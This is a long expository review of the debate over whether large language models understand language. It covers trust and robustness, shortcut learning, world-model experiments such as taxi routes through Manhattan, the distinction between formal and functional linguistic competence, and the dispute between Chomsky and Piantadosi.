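# Cognitive scientists and linguists on whether language models understand, and what follows for trust and robustness

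## Why Mitchell and Krakauer tie trust in language models to understanding

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. A neural network is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. During training, the network predicts a hidden piece of text, and the training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct prediction more likely next time. The correct answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything by hand. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further for particular uses, for instance on people's ratings of its replies or on tasks with answers that a computer can check.

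Language models hold conversations, write software and pass examinations. Cognitive scientists and linguists disagree over whether they also understand language and the world it describes, and by 2022 the argument had become heated. Part of the disagreement is over what "understand" means. But several participants think the question also matters in practice, because it affects how far people can trust these systems, that is, rely on their answers or actions without checking each one. In their view, robustness connects understanding to trust. A robust system still performs well when a task changes in ways that should not matter, or when conditions are unfamiliar.

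Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and complex-systems researcher David Krakauer, both at the Santa Fe Institute, were early to tie trust in language models to understanding. They posted their paper, *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, in October 2022, and PNAS published it in 2023. They wrote that how machines understand the world has "real stakes for how much we can trust them" to drive, diagnose illness, teach children and look after old people. Most of the paper surveys other people's views, so readers have to infer Mitchell and Krakauer's argument about trust from what they say about understanding.

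### Two camps

One camp holds that large language models understand language, if not yet as well as people do. Its members note that OpenAI's GPT-3 did surprisingly well on standard tests of language understanding, and that Google's larger PaLM often equalled or beat human scores on them. Models also improved markedly as developers made them bigger and trained them on more text, which led some researchers to expect that scale alone would bring human-level understanding.

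The other camp relies on a distinction between form and meaning, which Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued for in 2020. A model that learns only from text learns which words tend to occur together. On this view, meaning connects words to something outside language, and a model cannot learn that connection from word patterns alone, however many it is given. Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate the point with the word "tickle". A language model can use the word but has never had the sensation, and understanding a tickle means connecting the word with a sensation rather than with another word. Sceptics add that people who find the models' fluency convincing have fallen for the Eliza effect, the human tendency to credit machines with understanding on slight evidence.

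Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill answered with conceptual-role theory, which holds that a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts. Knowing what "aunt" means, for example, is mostly knowing how aunts are related to sisters, parents and nieces, and text is full of such relations. If the theory is right, a model trained on text could capture important parts of meaning without ever touching anything. This argument works better for "aunt" than for "tickle", and the two sides may disagree partly because they are thinking of different words.

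In a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, 51% of the 480 respondents agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", while 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so agreeing did not mean crediting the models of 2022 with understanding. The near-even split shows that specialists had no shared test for understanding.

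### What a high score can hide

Mitchell and Krakauer distrust test scores as evidence of understanding. Their main example is a test in which BERT, an early language model from Google, had to pick which of two statements fitted a short argument. One argument held that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The statements were that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. Choosing correctly seems to require some understanding of what a felony is and what the speaker wants to establish.

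BERT came close to human scores. Researchers then noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict which statement was correct. When they altered the test so that these words no longer predicted the answer, BERT's performance fell to about the level of random guessing.

Shortcut learning means scoring well on a test by using accidental patterns in its data instead of the ability the test was designed to measure. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions. It had learned to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign of cancer, because malignant lesions in its training data more often had a ruler beside them. A doctor who relied on the network could therefore have been misled by the presence or absence of a ruler.

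Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that at the scale of current models any test may contain shortcuts of this kind, in patterns too subtle for people to spot. The suspicion is reasonable, but it makes their position lopsided, because success hardly counts in a model's favour while failure counts against it. They treat brittleness, meaning unpredictable errors and poor generalisation, as a key sign that understanding is missing, but a high score may only mean that nobody has found the shortcut yet. The fair solution is to disable the suspected shortcut and see whether the score drops, as the researchers who tested BERT did.

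### Understanding as a causal model

Mitchell and Krakauer admit that humanlike understanding has no rigorous definition, but they draw an account of it from cognitive science. People have concepts, which are internal models of things, situations, events and themselves, and these include knowledge of what causes what. These models let people predict, explain, test a guess by acting on the world, and reason about what would happen if things were different. The models are also compact. Mitchell and Krakauer compare this to astronomy, which went from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses to Newton's short causal account in terms of gravity.

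AI researchers use the related term "world model" for a stable internal representation of things and their relations that a system can update and use to make predictions. The term covers a wide range of models, which Mitchell ranks on a scale taken from the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas. The lowest level is a look-up table of memorised answers. With a map of the solar system, a system can also answer questions that nobody wrote down in advance, such as which planet is nearest the Sun. With an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, it can also work out where the planets will be. It needs a simulator that includes gravity to work out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier. A system can answer more unfamiliar questions at each level than at the one below, which is the intuitive reason for expecting causal models to make behaviour robust. Mitchell found some evidence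 of maps in language models, and of something like orreries, but not much of causal simulators.

Experiments with pulleys fit that verdict, at least for older models. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus the drawing code for pulley systems and asked by what factor each system reduced the force needed to lift a weight. The models were exactly right in 23% to 26% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing among the five possible values. Their estimates rose with the number of pulleys, which is a sensible rule of thumb. They could usually tell a working system from a jumble of the same parts, but they did no better than guessing when the other system's ropes were connected but passed no force to the weight.

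Mitchell and Krakauer reduce the debate to a few questions and leave them open. Is it a category mistake to speak of understanding in systems that link words only to other words? Do the models form something like human concepts even without physical experience, and does scale improve those concepts? If they do not form such concepts, could an enormous system of statistical correlations still produce abilities that match or exceed human understanding? They suggest that AI may have produced new modes of understanding, "new species in a larger zoo of related concepts". They expect statistical models to do best on problems that require huge amounts of recorded knowledge, and human intelligence to do best where knowledge is limited and causal mechanisms are strong.

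### The argument about trust

Mitchell and Krakauer never set out their link to trust as a formal argument. Put together from the paper, it runs roughly as follows:

- Understanding consists of concepts built into causal mental models.
- Such models make behaviour robust.
- Robust behaviour is what people need before they can trust a system to drive or to diagnose.

A system with humanlike understanding would therefore meet the requirements for trust, but this doesn't imply that a system without it deserves no trust. That would follow only if causal models were the only route to robustness, and Mitchell and Krakauer's question about enormous statistical systems leaves open the possibility of another.

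In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) criticize the claim that understanding consists of causal models. They use Douglas Hofstadter's thought experiment about a network of falling dominoes that works as a computer and tests whether a number is prime. When someone enters 641, a certain domino never falls. Someone using a world model that tracks every domino could explain this by saying that its neighbours never fell, nor did theirs, and so on back along the chain, but the explanation people would want is that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi make the same point about mathematical proofs, where a reader can check every step without seeing why the steps come in that order, and about Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. A student may picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits and still not understand the theory without knowing that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms emit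 light only at sharp, separate frequencies.

A defender of the world-model account could add "641 is prime" to what the world model tracks. Gupta and Pruthi reply that the notion of a world model then explains nothing, since one could answer any failure of understanding by adding the missing insight to the model. They argue that having a world model is not enough for understanding, but they do not claim that AI systems cannot understand.

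This is a stronger objection to less demanding versions of the view than to Mitchell and Krakauer's, which also requires abstraction and the ability to explain. It also has only limited bearing on trust. A simulator that tracks every domino will be right about 641 and about the next number too, so a person who only wants correct predictions can rely on it. But the simulator cannot explain why its predictions are correct. Mitchell and Krakauer want machines to act "robustly and transparently", and the domino example bears on transparency.

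### Altered puzzles

Experiments can test the link between causal models and robustness. Psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, a b c d turns into a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined whether this skill carried over to unfamiliar alphabets. They reordered between 2 and 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and included the new alphabet in each question. With b and u swapped, for instance, a u c d turns into a u c e.

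They gave such problems to 263 people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simple problems, people still did well, but the models' accuracy fell sharply. On the complicated ones, both did badly with any alphabet, so they differed less. In a set of number puzzles, moving the blank space from its usual corner lowered the models' accuracy but not people's, while replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either. In analogies between stories, the order of the possible answers affected the models' choices but not people's.

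The Los Angeles group, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), had already answered an earlier round of these experiments in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to work out where each letter stands in an unfamiliar list. When GPT-4 could write and run code to look up the positions, it did about as well as their human participants. Without the code it did significantly worse. Lewis and Mitchell have a partial answer, since their models could generally name the next letter in a made-up alphabet when asked directly. Whether a model fails at counting or at analogy hardly matters for trust, because it still fails the task, but it does affect the remedy, which in this case was a tool rather than a better grasp of analogy.

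All of these models are old, and the nearest thing to a repeat on newer ones comes from Mitchell's own group. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used 480 puzzles, each showing a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3, a model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, solved about 76% of the puzzles when it received the grids as text, against 73% for people. The team also asked for the rule behind each answer. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% of people's. Some of the models' rules used the digits that stood for the colours, although those digits were arbitrary.

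The comparison is not quite even, because people saw pictures while o3 read digits, and the team could not classify about a fifth of the human rules. A later version of the paper avoids these problems with a simpler check, in which the team replaced the digits with symbols such as @ and # and ran GPT-5.2 on the better-known benchmark ARC-AGI-1. Its scores in two runs fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. This was a preliminary test of one model, which OpenAI has since superseded, and it included no human comparison. Still, a robust solver should not lose 14 points when only the symbols change. But GPT-5.2 kept more than four fifths of its score, whereas BERT's success disappeared when its shortcut was removed, so shortcuts seem to explain only part of what a model like GPT-5.2 can do.

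### Taxi rides through Manhattan

No one looked inside the systems in these experiments, so the results cannot show that a missing model of the task caused the failures. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to showing this. The researchers trained networks of the type used in language models only on turn-by-turn directions for taxi routes through Manhattan. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with random variation in the street lengths, and some from random wandering.

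The shortest-route model produced a legal route 99% of the time for pairs of start and destination it had not been trained on, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. The researchers then added detours. At each turn, there was a fixed probability that they would replace the model's choice with another legal turn, and the model had to continue from there. A 1% probability per turn cut the share of legal routes to 69%. Training routes averaged about 40 steps, so only about a third of the test routes would have included a detour. A single forced turn therefore seems usually to have been enough to make the model produce an illegal route.

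Vafa and colleagues attributed this to an incoherent internal map. When they drew the street plan implied by the random-wandering model's output, it included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Yet that model handled detours well. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, explained this by examining the networks' internal activity. They tested whether they could identify the taxi's current intersection from this activity. They also edited the encoded position to see whether the model would choose its next move as if it were at the new location. The random-wandering model mostly did. They found that it did have a faithful map, unlike the other two models.

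| The model learned from | Legal routes without detours (Vafa and colleagues) | With a 1% chance of a random detour per turn | With a 10% chance | Intersections that the model's activity identifies reliably (Beckmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 12.7% |
| Shortest routes with variation | 96% | 52% | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 99.6% |

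This is good support for the claim that an internal model of the world makes behaviour robust, but trust also requires the system to use that internal model reliably. When Beckmann and colleagues forced three quarters of the turns, always choosing the one that the model rated least likely, the random-wandering model reached its destination on only 63% of rides. Its map was intact, but it lost track of where it was. Its signal for the current intersection grew weak when a ride had gone on for a long time and the goal was still far away, which had almost never happened in training, and the signal for another intersection could then take over. Strengthening the correct signal raised the figure to 72%. Smaller models with maps of similar quality did better still, at about 78%.

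It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models, since Manhattan has a few thousand intersections and fixed rules. But Vafa and colleagues also tested some language models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had complete clues. Yet when two different sets of clues allowed exactly the same seatings, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected the same clue after the other.

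### Trust from testing alone

Perhaps none of this matters if people can test a system and trust it on the results. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define understanding by a system's behaviour, regardless of what happens inside it. On their definition, a system understands a subject if its average score on questions about the subject reaches a pass mark, such as 0.7, and it almost never gives a ridiculous answer, for example less than once in a thousand questions.

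The appeal is that anyone can check this by drawing questions at random, but confirming that failures are rare takes many questions. To be 95% confident that ridiculous answers come up less than once in a thousand questions, an examiner must ask about 3,000 random questions and get no ridiculous answers. For a limit of once in ten thousand, the number rises to about 30,000. The result also holds only while users ask the same mix of questions as the examiner did, so it doesn't cover unfamiliar conditions, which are half of what robustness means. Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose asking for explanations as well, because an explanation commits the system to answers on many similar questions. Beger and colleagues did much the same when they asked for rules, and the correct grids alone would not have revealed o3's shortcuts.

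Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, draws a harsher conclusion. He argues that because nobody has a workable theory of how a large neural network operates, no limited set of tests can justify confidence across unlimited uses, and the network needs a provably safe guardrail around it. This argument is probably too strong, since nobody has a workable theory of a surgeon's brain either. But patients share most of their concepts with surgeons, so they have a fair idea of the mistakes a tired surgeon might make. Nobody knows where a system that sorts shapes by the digits standing for their colours will next go wrong. The best case for tying trust to humanlike understanding therefore seems to be that such understanding makes failures easier to foresee, even if it does not make them rarer.

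Mitchell and Krakauer have since become more definite about the models. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) distinguish capability from intelligence and compare language models to calculators, which have outdone people at arithmetic for over a century without being intelligent. They define intelligence as doing "more with less", as when a mathematician explains many things with a few ideas. They regard it as unproven in language models, which show capability at best. The comparison complicates the argument about trust, because people trust calculators completely. But a calculator has one narrow job, and engineers know exactly how it does it. Neither is true of a language model used for both medical advice and writing software.

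## Fluent language and sound thinking as separate abilities

In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) argued that using language and thinking are separate abilities, and that much of the disagreement about language models comes from treating them as one. GPT-3, for example, wrote good English but was unreliable at adding three-digit numbers, which a calculator does without being able to write a sentence. The paper's first version was posted in January 2023, three months after Mitchell and Krakauer's paper.

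Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, from functional linguistic competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. Functional competence draws on reasoning, knowledge, tracking of situations and social judgment. "Paris is the capital of Italy" is grammatical but false, so its error is functional. "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" has a formal error, though a listener would still understand it. Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words, and the way they combine, as formal, and general knowledge of the things the words refer to as functional.

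### Two fallacies and one counterexample

Until recently, only people, who also have knowledge and can reason, produced fluent sentences, so listeners learned to treat fluent language as a sign of thought. Mahowald and colleagues trace two fallacies to this habit. The first is that anything good at language must be good at thought, which can lead enthusiasts to see general intelligence in a coherent paragraph. The second is that anything bad at thought must be bad at language. Critics commit it when they take a model's common-sense errors as proof that it is a poor model of human language.

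The two fallacies appeal to opposite camps, but they are logically equivalent. The first is "if a system is good at language, it is good at thought". The second is its contrapositive, "if a system is not good at thought, it is not good at language", so both are true or both are false. The only counterexample to either is a system that is good at language but not at thought. One such system disproves both, even if later systems have both abilities.

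### Language and thought in the brain

Mahowald and colleagues base the distinction on evidence from people. Human language processing relies on a set of connected areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, called the language network. To test whether it also handles mathematics, researchers use functional MRI to track volunteers' brain activity during a language task and a maths task. The language network responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically, read computer code, listen to music or work out what someone else is thinking. Logic, mathematics and code engage other areas, known as the multiple demand network, and patients with more damage there do worse on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems.

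The other main evidence comes from patients with global aphasia, usually caused by a stroke. They have lost almost all ability to produce or understand language, apart from a small set of words. Yet some can still play chess, do sums, reason about cause and effect and manage complicated social situations. If those skills depended on the language network, these patients should have lost them too.

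These patients, though, think well and speak badly, so strictly speaking they disprove the converse of the first fallacy, "if good at thought, then good at language". Semantic dementia is a closer match, because it leaves people able to speak but erodes their knowledge of the world. They may not know what colour a pumpkin usually is, even when the test uses pictures. Mahowald and colleagues mention the disease only briefly, but it comes nearest to the profile they found in language models.

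Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023), in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, object that language and thought may use separate brain mechanisms without having developed separately. An adult with aphasia may have relied on language for years while learning to reason. Mahowald and colleagues partly agree, noting that babies learn new categories more easily when the categories have names, and that children who gain access to language late are also late in social reasoning. The brain evidence therefore leaves open whether a system that learns only from text could also learn to think. It does show that language and reasoning can be separated once they have developed, which is enough for the case against the fallacies.

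### What models learn by predicting text

Mahowald and colleagues think text prediction has been enough for models to learn grammar, at least in English. A standard test called BLiMP consists of pairs of sentences such as "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over". A model gets a pair right if it rates the grammatical sentence as more probable. People score 89%, and one model scored 86% after training on roughly as much language as a child might encounter.

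Language models have some success with rare constructions, which makes it less likely that they simply memorise. English allows "Surprising though I know it may be", but a search of 7 billion sentences found only 58 examples of the pattern. Models are still somewhat sensitive to it, and they can distinguish some very rare grammatical constructions from equally rare ungrammatical ones. They can also make verbs agree with their subjects in nonsense sentences like "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", where meaning doesn't help. These results matter to the dispute between Chomsky and Piantadosi over what linguists can learn from language models.

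Leivada and colleagues doubt that models have even formal competence. When they asked ChatGPT to judge sentences, it sometimes missed agreement errors and then defended its verdict with an explanation that no speaker would give. They point out that people who know a rule consistently notice violations of it. But their examples are single conversations with a chatbot from early 2023, and explaining a verdict takes knowledge about grammar as well as the ability to use it. The BLiMP result is better evidence, though it does not show that models reach their answers as people do. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) argues that models and people use different methods even on purely formal tasks.

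Comparisons with the brain call for similar caution. A model's internal activity can help predict how the brain's language network will respond to a new sentence. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) links part of this match to grammar. After one model had trained on 5 to 13 billion tokens (pieces of text), a difference emerged between how well its activity predicted the left and right halves of the brain. The model began to write well-formed prose at the same point, but its scores in mathematics and common sense showed no matching change. Such correlations are coarse, as *The body in language, the language beyond the body* argues, and do not show that models and brains have similar circuitry.

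### Four kinds of functional skill

Functional competence was much patchier. In formal reasoning, GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but struggled to multiply them, and GPT-4 did well with small numbers but badly with long ones. Models also made mistakes on problems that had several steps or broke familiar patterns of wording. Prompting a model to write out its intermediate steps helped, but did not make it reliable.

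Models had learned a great deal about the world, but they also made up facts and could change their answer when the wording of a question changed. Common sense was difficult partly because people rarely write down what everyone already knows. Keeping models up to date was also difficult. A person who reads one sentence saying that a country has a new president will realise that the previous one is now a former president. To update a model, developers have to find the old fact among the parameters and change it without disturbing unrelated facts.

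Situation tracking means following where people and things are as a story or conversation goes on. Models could do some of this, but they made mistakes that people would not make, such as "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." Both sentences are grammatical, but the second refers to a dog that does not exist.

In social reasoning, fine-tuned models did nearly as well as people on metaphors and polite lies but were weaker on sarcasm and jokes. The most heated dispute was over false-belief tasks, in which one character moves an object while another is away, and the model has to say where the absent character thinks it is. One paper claimed that models had mastered such tasks. Other researchers then added simple controls, such as having someone tell the absent character about the move, and the models' accuracy fell below chance, which again looks like shortcut learning.

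Later studies that followed language models through training found that models learn grammar first. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), the open model OLMo 2 passed 80% on the grammar benchmark BLiMP within 25 billion tokens. It needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on false-belief tasks, and its results on them remained erratic. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that the small Pythia models' grammar scores levelled off early, while their scores for physical common sense and situation tracking lagged behind.

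The gap also shows up in single words and phrases. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) reports that models trained on a human-scale amount of text learned the form of the expression "let alone" but not what it means. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) reports that models with similarly limited training do not use words such as "a" and "the" as well as English-speaking children do by age two or three. Some models trained on far more text do as well as the children, but others do not.

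### What fluency is worth as evidence

Mahowald and colleagues say little about trust directly. But if a system can be good at language and bad at thought, as they argue, then fluent writing is poor evidence that an answer is right.

People find it hard to remember that fluent language doesn't imply sound thinking. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote Eliza, a chatbot that mostly matched keywords and turned users' statements back into questions. People still credited it with intelligence and intentions, a tendency now called the Eliza effect. Modern models give users far more reason to make the same mistake, although Mahowald and colleagues did not measure how often they do. Users can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a model that reasons badly must be bad at language, for example by refusing its help with grammar after seeing it fail at long multiplication.

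Evaluations therefore need to state which competence they measure. Mahowald and colleagues also want them to report whether the model was fine-tuned on the task, because people often credit language models in general with skills that only fine-tuned ones have. In the worst case, the model was trained on the test questions themselves. They also call for varied tasks, prompts and scenarios, which help reveal when a model relies on shortcuts.

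Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, doubt that such tests can separate the two competences cleanly. A psychologist can test a person with aphasia without using words, but tests of reasoning in language models are usually written as text, so a model may succeed through a shortcut in the wording. They suggest running each question several times and in several paraphrases. They also want testers to treat thought as a matter of degree, because people often reason badly and nobody concludes that they cannot think.

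### Looking for two mechanisms inside models

Mahowald and colleagues speculated that a model with both competences would need, or at least benefit from, separate machinery for each, as in the brain. Developers could design the separation in, or it could emerge during training. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) checked whether it had emerged in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, none of them fine-tuned. They used five formal tasks, including subject-verb agreement and the plurals of made-up words, and five functional ones, including naming a country's capital and remembering which object is in which box.

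For each task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of internal connections that can do the task almost on its own. To test a possible circuit for subject-verb agreement, they gave the model "The keys on the cabinet" but replaced all activity outside the circuit with the activity that "The key on the cabinet" produces. If the model still gave "are" a higher probability than "is", the circuit was enough to produce the correct agreement. They accepted a circuit once it recovered at least 85% of the model's normal performance. For agreement, less than 1% of the connections was enough on average.

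They then compared circuits by overlap and transfer. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number found in at least one of them. Transfer is how well the circuit for one task performs another, on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance when all the activity comes from the altered sentence.

| Tasks compared | Median overlap | Median transfer |
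|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal and one functional task | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Two grammar circuits share hardly more connections than a grammar circuit and a functional one, so the overlap figures give no evidence of a single language region. The overlap doesn't seem to result from posing the functional tasks in words, since it was about as large for bare sums such as "25 + 3 =", which the team tried in one model. The transfer figures do suggest a divide between formal and functional tasks. When the team grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks ended up together, and the grouping was even clearer when they repeated the analysis with larger components or single neurons.

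Hanna and colleagues defend transfer as a valid measure because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most. But a typical score of 0.11 means that a circuit for one grammar task recovers only about a ninth of the model's performance on another, so these small models had at most a weak tendency towards separate mechanisms. The idea is modelled on the human brain, but some neuroscientists think the case for a distinct language network there relies too heavily on MRI.

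### Research-level physics and mathematics

Much of the evidence on reasoning is now out of date. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write and run scripts, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. The team had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions. Without web search, the model got 46 right.

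In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

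The failures of 2024 were not permanent limits, and Mahowald and colleagues did not present them as such. They argued that text prediction alone "appears insufficient" for functional competence, but they expressly did not claim that such competence was out of reach for language-based models. They noted that developers were already improving it with fine-tuning and outside programs. GPT-6 Astra has had both, so its results fit the paper.

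The success of a fine-tuned model with tools fits a claim about text prediction alone perhaps too easily, because it could never have counted against that claim. The claim would be doubtful if the ability came mostly from text prediction and fine-tuning only brought it out. Van Dijk and colleagues saw evidence for this in 2023, and Hanna and colleagues cite work suggesting that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing circuits. Neither group studied systems as capable as GPT-6 Astra, so how much each stage of training contributes to research-level reasoning remains uncertain.

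The paper's preference for modular designs now looks less justified. Mahowald and colleagues suggested that models would need to copy the brain's division of labour, with language in one part and reasoning in others. Current agents do use outside tools, but the language model itself does a large part of the reasoning when it chooses the method, sets up the equations and writes the scripts.

Their warning about fluency has held up better. Chandra and colleagues gave the same problems to five agents, all built on models that write fluent English. With web search, the agents scored between 21 and 49 out of 50, and a user could not have told the best from the worst by the quality of their prose. One problem was set in four-dimensional spacetime, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas from a published paper that hold only in five dimensions.

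Even the best agents have uneven abilities. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, which they did not try to quantify, agents have poor taste in problems and are not good at switching to an easier but equally interesting question when the first is too hard. The reasoning in the Riemann proof was sound, but mathematicians still have no readable explanation of it. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

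## Chomsky's charge that language models cannot explain, and Piantadosi's answer

Mahowald and colleagues credited language models with good grammar but doubted their reasoning. Noam Chomsky, who credited them with neither, founded generative linguistics, the research tradition that explains language by an innate system of grammatical principles, often called universal grammar. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull argued in *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (New York Times, 8 March 2023) that programs like ChatGPT have "ineradicable defects".

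### Four claims in a newspaper essay

Chomsky and colleagues mainly argue that language models can describe and predict but cannot explain. Someone who drops an apple can describe or predict its fall. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, and that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. They think the mark of intelligence is the ability to say what could and could not be the case, and that machine learning lacks this ability. Mitchell and Krakauer think humanlike understanding requires much the same ability, but they leave open whether models could acquire it.

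The essay also claims that models learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". An impossible language is an artificial language whose rules, according to some linguists, no human could acquire in the normal way. One such rule would put "not" three words after the verb, whatever those words are. Generative linguists hold that human grammars work with phrases and never count words, because children are born expecting phrases.

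Chomsky and colleagues infer from this lack of limits that the models' predictions will always be "superficial and dubious". Their example is "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means there is no reasoning with John. A program might predict that it means John will not talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something.

Finally, they call the models amoral. Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to transform Mars so that people could live there. It summarised arguments on both sides and, when he asked for its own view, replied that it had none. They attribute this to "moral indifference born of unintelligence".

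Apart from the Mars conversation, they report no test of their own. They say only that a program "may well" misread the sentence about John, which is weak support for a claim about what such programs will always do.

### A trained model as a theory of language

Piantadosi (2024) answered the essay in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, a chapter he first posted as a manuscript in 2023. He attacks Chomsky's linguistics as a whole, including its separation of grammar from meaning, its low regard for probability and its appeal to innate principles.

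He argues that a trained language model is itself a theory of language. To show how this could be, he imagines a physicist who does not know whether gravity weakens in proportion to distance or to the square of the distance. One formula can cover both possibilities:

F = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r²

Here F is the force, r is the distance, and α is a number the physicist has to find from measurements. If α is 1, the formula reduces to 1/r, and if α is 0, it reduces to 1/r². At a distance of 2, for example, the force is 1/2 if α is 1 and 1/4 if α is 0, so a measurement of 1/4 favours the inverse-square law. The physicist has thus chosen between two theories just by adjusting a parameter.

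A language model's billions of parameters can express an enormous range of possible grammars. Piantadosi argues that training searches this range for whatever predicts text best, and that the result is a theory even if nobody can yet read it.

Language models learned grammar even though nobody built Chomsky's principles into them. A classic argument for innate principles concerns English questions. To turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question, a speaker has to move the "is" of the main clause to the front. Moving whichever "is" comes first would give the ungrammatical "Is the accordion that being repaired is out in the rain?" The correct rule depends on how the sentence divides into phrases, and Chomsky concluded that children must already expect such structure. ChatGPT formed the question correctly in early 2023, and Piantadosi cites more rigorous tests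 that earlier models also passed. This is good evidence that a learner with a huge amount of text can learn grammar without built-in principles, but it doesn't settle whether children do.

Piantadosi also notes that the models of early 2023 already handled several of the essay's examples, including counterfactual reasoning and the sentence about stubborn John. He concedes that they were weaker at reasoning than at language, and that they trained on at least a few thousand times as much text as a child hears. He expects parts of Chomsky's work to last, such as the search for the mental computations behind language and the discovery of revealing kinds of sentences.

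### Prediction, explanation and the data children need

Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, object that the gravity example works only because physics had already supplied both laws. Fitting the parameter only chose between them. Neural networks can also predict how three bodies will move under one another's gravity, a problem that no general formula solves, and nobody treats those networks as a replacement for physics. Linguistic theory, by contrast, can explain why "she walks" is right and "she walk" is wrong. It also predicts that no language makes the verb agree with the third noun in the sentence.

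Piantadosi replies that some systems may be too complex for any theory that people can grasp intuitively, and that quantum mechanics is good science although nobody finds it intuitive. The comparison only weakly supports his point, because physicists can write down the equations of quantum mechanics and derive new predictions from them, which nobody can do with a list of billions of parameters. His argument that Chomsky's explanations are also incomplete is stronger, since nobody has shown how the brain or the genome encodes the innate principles.

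Another linguist, Roni Katzir, pointed to patterns that seem to hold in all languages. No known language, for example, has sound patterns that work like palindromes, and words such as "every" and "most" have only certain kinds of meaning. If innate biases explain these patterns, a theory of language must include those biases. Piantadosi answers that memory limits might explain the missing palindromes and that the restrictions on "every" and "most" may follow from more general principles, though he does not claim to have established either explanation.

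The amount of data is a bigger problem for Piantadosi. Kodner and colleagues estimate that children hear at most about ten million tokens a year. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion, which a child would need 30,000 years to hear. Piantadosi answers that models learn about the world from most of this text and need far less to learn grammar. He cites work in which models learned most grammatical features from 10 to 100 million words, and the BLiMP result that Mahowald and colleagues reported also supports this.

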